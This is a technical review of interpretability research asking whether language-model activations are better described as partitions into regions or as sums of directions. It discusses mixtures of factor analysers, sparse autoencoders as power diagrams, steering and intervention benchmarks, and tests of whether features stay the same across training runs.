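Using the region's mean as a direction doesn't solve the problem. With eight regions, the region where all three features are present has the mean (3, 2, 1). Ranking the eight activations by similarity to this mean gives an AUROC of 1 for the heaviest feature, 0.75 for the middle one and 0.63 for the lightest. The mean points mostly along the heaviest feature, so the lighter ones affect the ranking less.

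Real features suit the method better than these, because their weights vary. "French" may have a small weight in most activations and the largest weight in a few. Those few can form a region, and averaging them tends to cancel whatever else they contain, leaving a fairly clean direction for French. That direction can detect French in activations that belong to other regions. This may be why region means did so well on AxBench, where a text about a concept usually has at least one word that expresses it strongly.

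This does not help with a feature that is never the heaviest. Rumbelow's example is grammatical role, which always appears alongside a heavier feature for the word itself. A fine enough partition may separate the roles within each word, but a label based on what the members of a region have in common will probably still be the word. She adds that the method may miss even a feature that is the heaviest in some places, depending on which activations it samples and where the borders fall.

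She suggests subtracting the means of a region's nearest neighbours from its own mean and interpreting the difference. In the example, the regions at (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, −1) differ only in the lightest feature, and subtracting the second mean from the first gives (0, 0, 2). The three other pairs of regions that differ only in that feature give the same difference. If the differences agreed this well in a real model, a single direction would be the most compact way to record them.

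## The case for regions with their own local directions

If French moved activations in a different direction in each region, no single vector could represent the shift, and each region would need its own directions. Shafran and colleagues built dictionaries with such local directions, which describe an activation by its region and then by its position relative to the region's centre.

### A centre and ten directions

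Their model is the mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s. It treats each activation as the result of a random process. The process picks one of K regions, choosing region k with probability π_k, and then generates

x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre, or centroid, and W_k is a matrix with R columns. The R entries of z_k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is noise that is independent in every dimension. Each region is therefore a cloud around its centroid, stretched along a few directions and thin in all the others. Its covariance is

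C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, which all regions share.

Given an activation, Bayes' rule yields the probability that it came from region k, known as the region's responsibility:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

N is the Gaussian density. An activation near a border may belong 60% to one region and 40% to another, so an MFA is strictly a soft partition. Assigning each activation to the region with the highest responsibility produces an ordinary partition, but not a Voronoi partition. When regions have different shapes, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the borders are generally curved and an activation can belong to a region whose centre is not the nearest.

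For example, suppose region A has its centre at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Region B has its centre at (4, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The point (4, 0) is twice as far from A's centre as from B's. But it is 1.3 standard deviations from A's centre and 4 from B's, so if the two regions are equally common, A's responsibility for it is over 99%.

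To rebuild an activation, the model estimates the local coordinates for each region,

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

and adds up μ_k + W_k ẑ_k over the regions, weighted by responsibility. When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the reconstruction has just two parts, a centroid and a local offset. (Budd and colleagues prove that local principal components, which are close relatives of these factors, give the best piecewise affine reconstruction.)

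The single columns of W_k have no fixed meaning. If Q is any rotation of the R coordinates, then

(W_k Q)(W_k Q)ᵀ = W_k Q Qᵀ W_kᵀ = W_k W_kᵀ

so W_k and W_k Q describe the same cloud and fit the data equally well. Suppose one training run on a region about films finds one column for fantasy and one for television. Another run could return two columns that each mix fantasy with television. Only the span of the columns, the subspace in which the region varies, stays the same.

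Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. Each model was trained on 100 million activations, an average of about 3,100 per region in the largest models. Those models contain 352,000 vectors, counting centroids and local directions. An activation unlike anything in the training text still has to go to some region, even if none fits it well.

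### Narrow and broad regions

GPT-5-mini, a language model, classified the contents of 600 regions using 25 typical contexts from each. It labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared a token or a fixed phrase, and broad if they shared a wider theme. Three people also labelled 29 of the regions, and their labels all matched one another's and the model's.

One narrow region in Llama centres on the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centroid makes words such as "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, while individual local directions promote words related to sports leagues or government committees. A broad region covers film and television genres, with local directions for fantasy, television series and detective stories. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma, but most in Llama were still broad at 32,000 regions.

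This is roughly what we would expect from Rumbelow's account of heavy and light features. In a narrow region, the token is the heaviest feature and determines the region, while the lighter features of the context appear as variation inside it. An MFA needs fewer regions than a plain partition because light features can add together inside a region.

GPT-5-mini also labelled the columns. Those in narrow regions more often tracked the form of the text, such as punctuation or capital letters, while those in broad regions more often tracked meaning. This result is less reliable because agreement among the human labellers was low, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The labels also describe single columns, which another training run could have mixed differently.

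A feature can extend over several regions. For each of 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions, the team had GPT-5-mini judge which of the three nearest neighbours, by distance between centroids, shared the region's theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. For instance, happiness and surprise have separate regions in a neighbourhood about emotions.

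The study doesn't compare these figures with randomly chosen regions. Chance alone would produce the 61% only if any two regions had a 27% probability of sharing a theme, which seems too high for thousands of regions with themes ranging from catheters to superheroes. Nearby regions probably have related meanings but, as with the colour in brackets, the partition doesn't indicate which regions belong together.

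### Swapping one variable at a time

The team's most informative experiments test whether regions contain information that the network uses. They come from MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside a model. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, takes the part of an activation thought to hold a variable in one run, and copies it into the other run. If the output changes as it should, the method has located the variable correctly.

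RAVEL, one of the benchmark's tasks, concerns facts about places. Copying the continent from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, but should not change its answer about the language of Paris. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions, and its variable is a pointer to the position of the correct answer. Copying the pointer from a question whose third option is correct into another question should make the model choose the third option there.

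For each dictionary, a procedure with access to labelled examples learns which entries to copy. With an MFA, these can include the identity of the region and any of the local coordinates. These are the percentages of correct outcomes:

| Model and variable | SAE | PCA | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
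| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA uses the main axes of variation across all activations, DBM selects individual entries of the activation vector, and DAS uses labels to learn a single subspace for all inputs. The MFA beats the autoencoder on every row and DBM on five of eight.

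This comparison used new, smaller MFAs instead of the large ones. They were trained on the benchmark's own training examples, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and the reported results are from the best combination of settings. The autoencoders were trained on general text, so some of the MFA's lead may come from fitting the dictionary to the task.

Because there are few regions, the next experiment tests a coarse partition. In this experiment, run on Gemma, the procedure could copy centroids but not local coordinates. A separate test removed the regions and fitted one factor analysis with the same number of directions to all activations.

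| What the procedure could copy | Continent | Language | Country | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and local coordinates | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| One set of directions, no regions | As in the first row | As in the first row | As in the first row | 35.0 |

The RAVEL scores do not drop when only the centroids are used. A few dozen regions are enough to change the model's answers about a place's continent, which is the best causal evidence so far that region membership can represent a feature.

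The result is weaker for country and language. In Gemma's last four layers, the autoencoder and DBM both score between 50.3 and 50.6 for country and about 54.6 for language. Such close agreement between different methods suggests that an intervention that changes nothing useful would get the same scores. If so, the centroids' scores of about 59 for country and 64 for language are only about nine points above that baseline. The three variables are also closely related, since a country determines its continent and usually its main language, so they can't show how well a partition handles features that vary independently.

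The regions aren't necessary for RAVEL either. A single set of 10 or 20 directions did just as well, so a researcher could describe these variables with or without regions.

The answer position behaves differently. There, the drop from 80% to 39% lowers the score to that of layers where the method finds almost no usable pointer. In the 17 layers before the one where Gemma's score jumps to 80%, the full MFA scores between 36% and 47%. Both reduced versions, centroids alone and one small set of directions, score within or below that range, so the MFA needs both regions and local directions to find the pointer.

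One likely reason is that the pointer is a small feature that occurs with every subject. Questions about different subjects lie far apart, so the regions divide by subject, and a single factor analysis uses its 25 or 50 directions to capture the same large differences. Once the centroids account for those differences, the local directions can capture what remains. Similarly, weekdays formed clean clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the surrounding text.

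This explains why regions help to find the pointer, but it doesn't show that the network stores the pointer differently in each region. The DAS column suggests that it doesn't, because a single subspace for all inputs reaches 92% on both Gemma and Llama, well above the MFA. PCA also uses the same directions everywhere, and it nearly matches the MFA on Gemma and beats it on Llama. The pointer seems to have global directions, but they are hard to find without labels unless something first removes the larger variation.

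### Steering towards a place

In the steering experiments, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a centroid,

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

and let the model continue the words "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the region's theme and how fluent it was. For autoencoders, the team added a multiple of a latent's direction, the usual procedure. On Gemma, the centroids' median score was about twice that of the latents, and on Llama it was about a third higher, with layer 8 as an exception. Simple prompting and a supervised method, ReFT-r1, did better than both.

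Centroids worked much worse as directions. When the team added a multiple of the centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it, the average score in a test on Gemma fell from 0.24 to 0.12. They take this as a sign that a centroid is a location. However, a raw centroid includes what all activations share, so adding it to an activation adds that shared part a second time. A fairer test would subtract the overall mean from the centroid first.

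Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *MAxBench*, comparing ten methods on six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They trained a new MFA with 9,000 regions on general text and used labelled examples to choose one region per concept. They then drew random points from the chosen region and moved the language model's activations towards them. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the text mentions the concept, how many different members appear, how fluent the text is and whether it still follows the instruction.

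On Gemma-3-1B, the MFA scored 1.40 and the autoencoder 0.99. Methods that built a subspace from labelled examples of the concept scored between 1.54 and 1.59. The MFA's advantage over the autoencoder therefore carries over to another model and another laboratory, but not in every case. For days of the week on Llama-3.1-8B, the MFA scored 0.32 and the autoencoder 1.40, perhaps because no single region of that MFA covered the days well.

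The most relevant comparison drops the local directions and samples equally in all directions around the concept's average activation. This scored 1.39 on Gemma-3-1B, almost the same as the MFA. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that, on that model, choosing the right centre may matter at least as much as choosing the right directions around it. On the three other models, sampling without chosen directions did substantially worse than the MFA, so the directions mattered too. Autoencoder latents have no centre, and in this benchmark the team sampled from the latents' span around the origin, which probably explains part of their low score.

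### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues also report a striking difference in how much of each decomposition makes sense to people. If an activation's reconstruction is the sum of parts v_i, its interpretability fraction is

Σ_{i interpretable} ‖v_i‖ / Σ_i ‖v_i‖

An MFA's parts are the centroid and the local offset, and an autoencoder's are the active latents, each multiplied by its value. The fraction averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for autoencoders, over 50 activations per method in each setting.

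The measure weights parts by length, which favours a method with one long part that is easy to interpret. Activations at a layer usually share a common offset, and every centroid includes it. Suppose the common offset has length 10, the region-specific part is perpendicular to it and has length 3, and the local offset has length 2. The centroid then has length √109, or about 10.4. If only the centroid is interpretable, the interpretable fraction is 0.84. It would be 0.60 without the common offset, which carries no information about the particular input. With these lengths, an average of 0.96 would be possible even if the local offset were uninterpretable for one activation in four.

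An autoencoder can store the common offset in its constant b_dec, which the fraction doesn't include. Some researchers remove the offset before training. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of a vision model so that the latents capture variation around the average. Subtracting the overall mean from each centroid would make the comparison between the two methods fairer. The study doesn't give the lengths of its centroids, so the size of this effect is unknown.

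The two methods were also tested differently. For autoencoders, a language model judged whether a latent's published description fitted the token and its context. Its judgments agreed fairly well with human judgments (kappa = 0.61), but the test depends on the quality of the descriptions, and descriptions of this kind often matched their latents poorly on AxBench.

Human judges assessed the local offset without a description written in advance. They compared each activation with ten others from the same region that had the most similar local coordinates and ten that had the least similar. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation shared a clear concept with the near group that was absent or much weaker in the far group. This test is easier to pass because nearby activations tend to have similar meanings anyway. Latents might also do well if judges compared the activations with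 the most and least similar codes.

Even after a fair comparison, it would be unclear what a high fraction means. The two parts of an MFA may give a clear description of an activation, such as "the word *National* in a sports context", while an autoencoder might divide the same activation into 50 pieces, many of them obscure. The MFA's description is more useful for someone who wants to know what the activation is about. But it doesn't show whether "sports" here is the same feature as "sports" in the region for "League", because the MFA learns the two regions' directions separately.

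### A choice or a sum

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) makes the main objection to the method. An MFA models each activation as a position within a single region, so it represents "a choice among factors". If activations are sums of several factors, each with its own subspace, the MFA covers only the special case in which one factor is active. In the study's comparison, the MFA's overall reconstruction score levelled off near 0.47.

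The study proposes block-sparse featurizers as an alternative. These also use subspaces with several dimensions, but they add up points from a few of them:

x ≈ Σ_{b in S} W_b z_b

where S is the set of active subspaces. For vision models, Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that most concepts are multidimensional. This is close to the revised hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, in which features can need a plane but still add. It keeps the idea that a concept has an internal geometry and gives up the idea that each activation belongs to one region.

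The objection comes from the developers of a competing method, and it is decisive only if several large factors combine freely. An MFA can represent sums of light features within a region, as the answer position shows. But when two heavy features vary independently, an MFA may need a region for every combination, while a sum needs only one subspace for each feature.

Another objection is that the directions may not be local at all. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) tested this on seven language models. It started from one set of directions A₀ for all inputs and let the input change their lengths,

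A(x) = A₀ diag(1 + r(x))

where a small network predicts r(x) from the activation. This improved both reconstruction and the separation of meanings. Letting the input change the directions themselves more strongly gave high nominal selectivity, but the reconstruction of meaning collapsed. The study concludes that directions are shared and only their importance depends on the context. The collapse could partly be a failure of training, since a more flexible model is harder to fit, but the gain from changing lengths alone shows that at least some context dependence needs no new directions.

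Shafran and colleagues also found that adding a region's local directions often produced the expected narrower theme even when the activation came from outside that region. This suggests that the directions have meaning beyond the area near their own centroid. The examples are selected, and the team presents them as qualitative evidence. A more direct test would measure whether regions that vary in the same respect have local subspaces containing the same vector. For example, the "National" and "League" regions both vary between sports and politics.

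## Whether sparse autoencoders are already partitions

A sparse autoencoder also divides activation space into regions, although its users usually discuss only its directions. Each region, or cell, contains all the activations that turn on the same set of latents. Budd and colleagues worked out the shape of these cells and what the autoencoder computes inside them. Their results place sparse autoencoders and k-means in the same family, so the two methods are more alike than they seem, though they differ in how many cells they produce.

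### One affine map per cell

Let S be the set of active latents for an activation x, and let P_S be the matrix that keeps the entries in S and sets all others to zero. The autoencoder then computes

x̂ = W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

P_S plays the same role here as the on/off matrix D(x) does for the network's own polytopes. It is constant within each cell, so the autoencoder applies a single affine function there. But these cells belong to the autoencoder, which researchers train after the network, so their borders need not have any bearing on what the network computes.

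Every cell is convex. In a ReLU autoencoder, an activation belongs to the cell for a set of latents S if every latent in S has a score above zero and every other latent has a score below zero. In a TopK autoencoder, every latent in S must have a higher score than every latent outside it. Each condition places the activation on one side of a flat boundary. If two activations meet every condition, so does every point on the line between them.

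A latent is usually active in many cells, and Hindupur and colleagues prove that its receptive field is the union of those cells. With TopK, this union can be non-convex even though each cell is convex.

ReLU and TopK also behave differently at the borders. A ReLU latent fades to zero as the activation approaches the border, so the reconstruction changes smoothly from one cell to the next. A TopK latent can drop from a large value straight to zero when another latent overtakes it, which makes the reconstruction jump.

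### Power diagrams

For TopK autoencoders, Budd and colleagues describe the whole arrangement of cells. They use power diagrams, which are Voronoi partitions with a weight α_i for each reference point μ_i:

C_i = {x : ‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i < ‖x − μ_j‖² − α_j for all j ≠ i}

If all the weights are equal, this is a Voronoi partition. Raising a point's weight enlarges its cell and shrinks the neighbouring cells, but the borders stay flat because the ‖x‖² terms still cancel.

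A K-th order power diagram assigns each activation to a set of K reference points instead of a single point. The cell for a set S contains the activations whose weighted distance to every point in S is smaller than to any point outside S. Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK autoencoder form a K-th order power diagram, and that every K-th order power diagram comes from some TopK autoencoder.

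The proof is short. Let w_i be latent i's row of W_enc and b_i its entry in b_enc. Take w_i as the reference point and 2b_i + ‖w_i‖² as its weight. The weighted distance is then

‖x − w_i‖² − 2b_i − ‖w_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i·x + b_i)

The term in brackets is the latent's score, and ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the K latents with the highest scores are the K whose reference points have the smallest weighted distances from x. A latent's vector can be read either as a direction along which to measure x or as a point from which to measure x's distance.

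A K-th order power diagram is also an ordinary one with a reference point for each set S, namely the mean of the vectors w_i in S. But many ordinary power diagrams can't arise from a TopK autoencoder in this way. With four latents and K = 2, the six reference points are the means of the six pairs. The mean for latents 1 and 2 plus the mean for 3 and 4 must then equal the mean for 1 and 3 plus the mean for 2 and 4. Six freely placed points would usually break this rule, so sharing vectors also restricts where the borders can go. (Budd and colleagues offer the corners of a regular hexagon as an impossible case, but the points (1, √3), (1, −√3), (0, 0) and (−2, 0) have exactly such corners as their pairwise means.)

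### Three latents in the plane

Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and a TopK autoencoder has three latents with encoder vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1) and no biases. The latents' scores are x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The borders between regions where TopK selects different latents are rays from the origin, along which two latents have equal scores.

| K | Active latents | The cell lies between the rays through | Angle |
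|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, −2) and (1, 1) | 108° |
| 1 | B | (1, 1) and (−2, 1) | 108° |
| 1 | C | (−2, 1) and (1, −2) | 143° |
| 2 | A and B | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 143° |
| 2 | B and C | (−1, 2) and (−1, −1) | 108° |
| 2 | A and C | (−1, −1) and (2, −1) | 108° |

The weights are 1 for A and B and 2 for C, which has the longer vector. They change which region some points belong to, such as (0, −0.3). The squared distances from this point to A, B and C are 1.09, 1.69 and 1.49, so a Voronoi partition would assign it to A. Subtracting the weights leaves 0.09, 0.69 and −0.51, so for K = 1 the power diagram assigns it to C. This matches the scores of 0, −0.3 and 0.3, which are highest for C.

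For K = 2, choosing the two highest scores is the same as rejecting the lowest, so the cells are those for K = 1 rotated by 180 degrees. A is now active in two cells that together span about 252 degrees. Because this angle is more than 180 degrees but less than 360, the region where A is active is not convex.

Many TopK autoencoders, including those of Hindupur and colleagues, also set negative scores to zero. With K = 2, this gives six cells, one for each latent alone and one for each pair. A plain ReLU autoencoder with the same latents has the same six cells. Three latents have eight possible sets of active latents, but these scores add up to zero, so away from the origin they can't all be positive or all be negative. In a large autoencoder the K highest scores are normally positive, so the two versions of TopK rarely differ.

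### From k-means to local components

Budd and colleagues compare three ways to rebuild an activation once its region is known.

| Method | Reconstruction within a region | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | The region mean, whatever the activation | One for each region |
| Sparse autoencoder | An affine function of the activation | Shared between regions |
| k-means with local principal components | The region mean plus an offset along the region's main axes | A separate set for each region |

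k-means is a limiting case of the autoencoder. Take K = 1, make the decoder vectors the region means ν_i, and choose the encoder so that latent i has the score

1 + ε(ν_i·x − ‖ν_i‖²/2)

for some tiny ε. The nearest mean has the highest score, so the cells are the k-means regions. As ε shrinks, the winning score approaches 1 and the reconstruction approaches the mean itself. The best TopK autoencoder with K = 1 is therefore at least as accurate as k-means with the same number of vectors, and it can also use the amount of the latent to follow differences within a region.

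Local principal components are more accurate still. Budd and colleagues prove that if each region i may use K_i directions, no affine function reconstructs the activations in that region better than

x̂ = x̄_i + Σ_ℓ (ξ_ℓ·(x − x̄_i)) ξ_ℓ

where x̄_i is the region mean and the vectors ξ_ℓ are the K_i axes along which the region's activations vary most. With a penalty λ for each direction used, the best choice keeps exactly those axes whose variance exceeds λ. A region that spreads out in many directions therefore gets more axes than a thin one.

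This accuracy requires a latent to have different decoder vectors in different cells, as the three-latent example shows. With K = 2, the values of two latents are enough to identify any point in the plane, so each cell could be reconstructed perfectly if it had its own decoder vectors. In the cell of A and B, A's decoder vector would have to be (1, 0) and B's would have to be (0, 1). In the cell of A and C, A's would have to be (1, −1) and C's would have to be (0, −1). No single vector for A works in both cells, so an autoencoder, which has only one decoder vector per latent, has errors in at least one of them.

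If each cell had its own vectors, "A has the value 2" would mean different things in different cells. Budd and colleagues make the same point about local principal components, where the first coordinate in one region is unrelated in meaning to the first coordinate in another. An MFA has the same problem with "sports" in its "National" and "League" regions. Shared vectors make it possible for a latent to mean the same thing in every cell, but whether a trained latent does so has to be tested.

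The team also compared the methods on 100 points in a plane, drawn from two noisy lines and a dense square. The autoencoder had 80 latents, of which one or three could be active. Its error was between that of k-means with three centres and that of the same three regions with one local axis each. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because the autoencoder had 80 vectors to describe 100 points. K-means with 80 centres would also have had very little error.

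### About 10⁹⁹ cells

So far, the comparison favours those who think in regions, since even their rivals' main tool turns out to be a partition. But the size of that partition matters. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active, has

C(16384, 32) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁹⁹

possible sets of active latents. ReLU autoencoders don't fix the number of active latents, so d latents have 2^d possible sets.

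Most sets of latents have a cell in a high-dimensional space, although many could in principle have none, as in the ReLU version of the three-latent example. Suppose the encoder vectors are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B. Adding any 32 of them gives an activation that scores about 1 on each of those latents and typically within 0.12 of zero on the others. With rare exceptions, that activation falls in the cell for exactly those 32 latents. Trained vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, but only an enormous loss of cells would make this partition coarse.

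Four billion training activations can occupy at most four billion cells, a tiny fraction of the total. Most occupied cells probably contain very few activations. Unlike k-means regions, the cells therefore don't sort activations into useful groups. A cell is closer to a unique identifier for a single activation, and specifying a cell takes about 330 bits.

The autoencoder can handle so many cells because it stores nothing for each one individually. Its 16,384 encoder vectors, as many decoder vectors, and some constants determine the affine function in every cell, including cells that no training example ever reached. Local principal components with 32 axes per cell would need about 10¹⁰¹ vectors, and almost none of the cells would have any data to fit them to. The partition is exact, but it can be described compactly only because the cells share directions. The twenty-cuts argument therefore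 applies to a trained autoencoder as well as to an invented layer, so a sparse autoencoder doesn't support the claim that a single coarse partition explains discrete features.

Zhang and colleagues similarly think the cells may be too small to interpret, because each one specifies the state of every latent. The region where a single latent is active can be too large and cover unrelated concepts. They propose using regions of intermediate size, where a few chosen latents are all active, whatever the others do. With 16,384 latents there are already about 134 million pairs, but a given pair may have no meaning, and its two latents may never even be active together.

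They tested such combinations using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 1 for a perfect match. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others in a plane, the best single ReLU latent scored 0.41. Requiring seven latents to be active together raised this to 0.89, because each latent excluded some of the neighbouring clusters. On image embeddings, five latents together raised the score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. The gain was small for one-star sentences in Yelp reviews, from 0.54 to 0.59 with three latents.

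For 12 of the 15 concepts in these experiments, however, the best score overall came from a single TopK latent. This result doesn't clearly favor individual directions, because the region where a TopK latent is active depends on the other latents' activations before the TopK step as well as on its own vector.

### Adding an adjective

If a cell corresponds to a list of the features present in an activation, adding a compatible feature should add to the list without changing the existing entries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". It compared the latents active on the noun, using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and autoencoders for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

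Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and more switched off as the team added adjectives. An autoencoder with exactly K active latents can't pass this test, because every latent that switches on forces another off. But the noun's latents also switched off in autoencoders without a fixed K.

Some of these losses may be harmless, because the adjective changes which word comes before the noun and moves the noun later in the sentence, and a latent that tracks either of these should switch off. In many of the other losses, the activation may have moved only just across a border. Bolik and colleagues found that, among lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun itself, rather than strongly negative ones.

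When the team built artificial activations by adding known directions, wide enough autoencoders did behave like lists, and the set of latents active for two features together was close to the union of the sets active for each. The failure on real text therefore suggests that the model's features don't combine so simply, or that the trained latents don't match them. In either case, a change of cell is poor evidence that a feature has appeared or disappeared. Overlap between active sets is still related to meaning. When the team grouped 30,000 snippets of text by this overlap, many of the groups made sense, such as one about political conferences.

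### Which latents, and how much

A sparse autoencoder's code consists of the set of active latents and their values. The autoencoder behaves like a partition if the set carries most of the information, and more like a coordinate system if the values do.

A sparse autoencoder can encode position on a circle mostly in the values of its latents or mostly in which latents are active. Four ReLU latents that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The set of active latents identifies only the quarter of the circle, and the values supply the rest. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on such a circle. The extra latents slightly reduced the training loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, with each latent active on only one of them. Twenty-four arcs have 48 ends, so the active set alone can distinguish up to 48 positions.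 A wider autoencoder therefore encodes more of the position on the same circle in the active set and less in the values.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* names the two extremes. In "capture", the same few latents are active everywhere on a curved shape, and their values record the position on it. In "tiling", different latents cover different stretches. The researchers made artificial 128-dimensional activations by adding points from several known shapes, then trained autoencoders with 512 latents on them. Capture was best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the autoencoder split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with many more, redundant latents became active at each point. The balance between partition and coordinates therefore depends partly on how many latents the researcher allows to be active, and finding a latent for each stretch of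 a curve doesn't show that the network divides the curve into those stretches.

### The shape each design presupposes

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. A ReLU latent can match only a concept that a flat boundary separates from everything else. Hindupur and colleagues point out that the same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets a latent to zero unless its score exceeds a threshold. A TopK latent suits concepts that differ in angle, but fixing K builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents.

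The team tested these limits on artificial data. One data set had six clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the outer three. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. A latent that covers an inner cluster and two others of the same size would score 0.5. A well-placed line could have included only one other cluster and scored about 0.67, so the flat boundary explains most of the failure but perhaps not all.

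For the other limit, they made five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK reproduced more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the number of dimensions along which that cluster varied. A small K therefore reproduced the broad clusters poorly, while a large K used more latents than the narrow clusters needed. ReLU and JumpReLU used different numbers of latents for different clusters and mostly avoided this problem.

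Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder without either restriction, called SpaDE. It has a prototype w_i for each latent and computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ d(x)), where d_i(x) = ‖x − w_i‖²

Sparsemax turns the negative distances into nonnegative values that sum to 1, many of them exactly zero. When the nearest prototype is closer than the runner-up by at least 1/λ in squared distance, it is the only active latent and has the value 1. As λ grows, the encoder therefore approaches the Voronoi partition of k-means. With a smaller λ, several nearby prototypes share the activation.

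SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. On activations from a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of image, SpaDE had the best-matching latents for every class and scored 1 on a few, including French horns and gas pumps.

These results show that a method close to a partition can find concepts that the standard designs miss. But the team acknowledges that it studied only mutually exclusive concepts, which suit partitions best. Concepts that can occur together could be a problem, as in the red-and-French example. SpaDE's training penalty pulls its prototypes towards real activations. If its decoder vectors also lie near real activations, SpaDE needs a separate vector for the point (3, 1), because that point is not a weighted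 average of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). It would then need a separate vector for every combination of such features.

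## Whether features and regions pass consistency tests

The features a network represents don't depend on the random seed of the program used to find them, so a method that finds real units should find the same ones each time it runs. Clustering researchers have long used this idea to choose the number of clusters, as von Luxburg explains in *Clustering Stability* (2010). Suppose the data form four clumps at the corners of a square. With four regions, k-means finds the same clumps in every sample. With two, it sometimes splits the square horizontally and sometimes vertically. With five, it splits one of the clumps, and which one varies with the sample.

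Rerunning a method is the simplest consistency test. Researchers have also compared different methods with each other, different networks with each other, and trained networks with random ones. Others have checked whether changing an activation has the effect expected from a unit's label.

### The same data, a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had about 32,000 latents, and both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

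Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs, and only 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The test's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, so it allows a fair amount of disagreement. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. That share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

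A latent can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. One that failed the test responded to the abbreviated country name in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

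Overlap depends heavily on the settings. It fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty agreed better than TopK ones. Very small dictionaries agree best. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 15 latents. On average, 93.3% of them had a match above 0.7 between any two of five runs. But 15 latents can record only the most prominent differences between activations.

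Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about larger dictionaries. They argue that researchers should report consistency routinely, and propose a score for two dictionaries with d latents each:

PW-MCC = (1/d) max_σ Σ_i |cos(a_i, a′_σ(i))|

Here a_i and a′_j are the latents' directions in the two runs, and σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M scored roughly 0.80.

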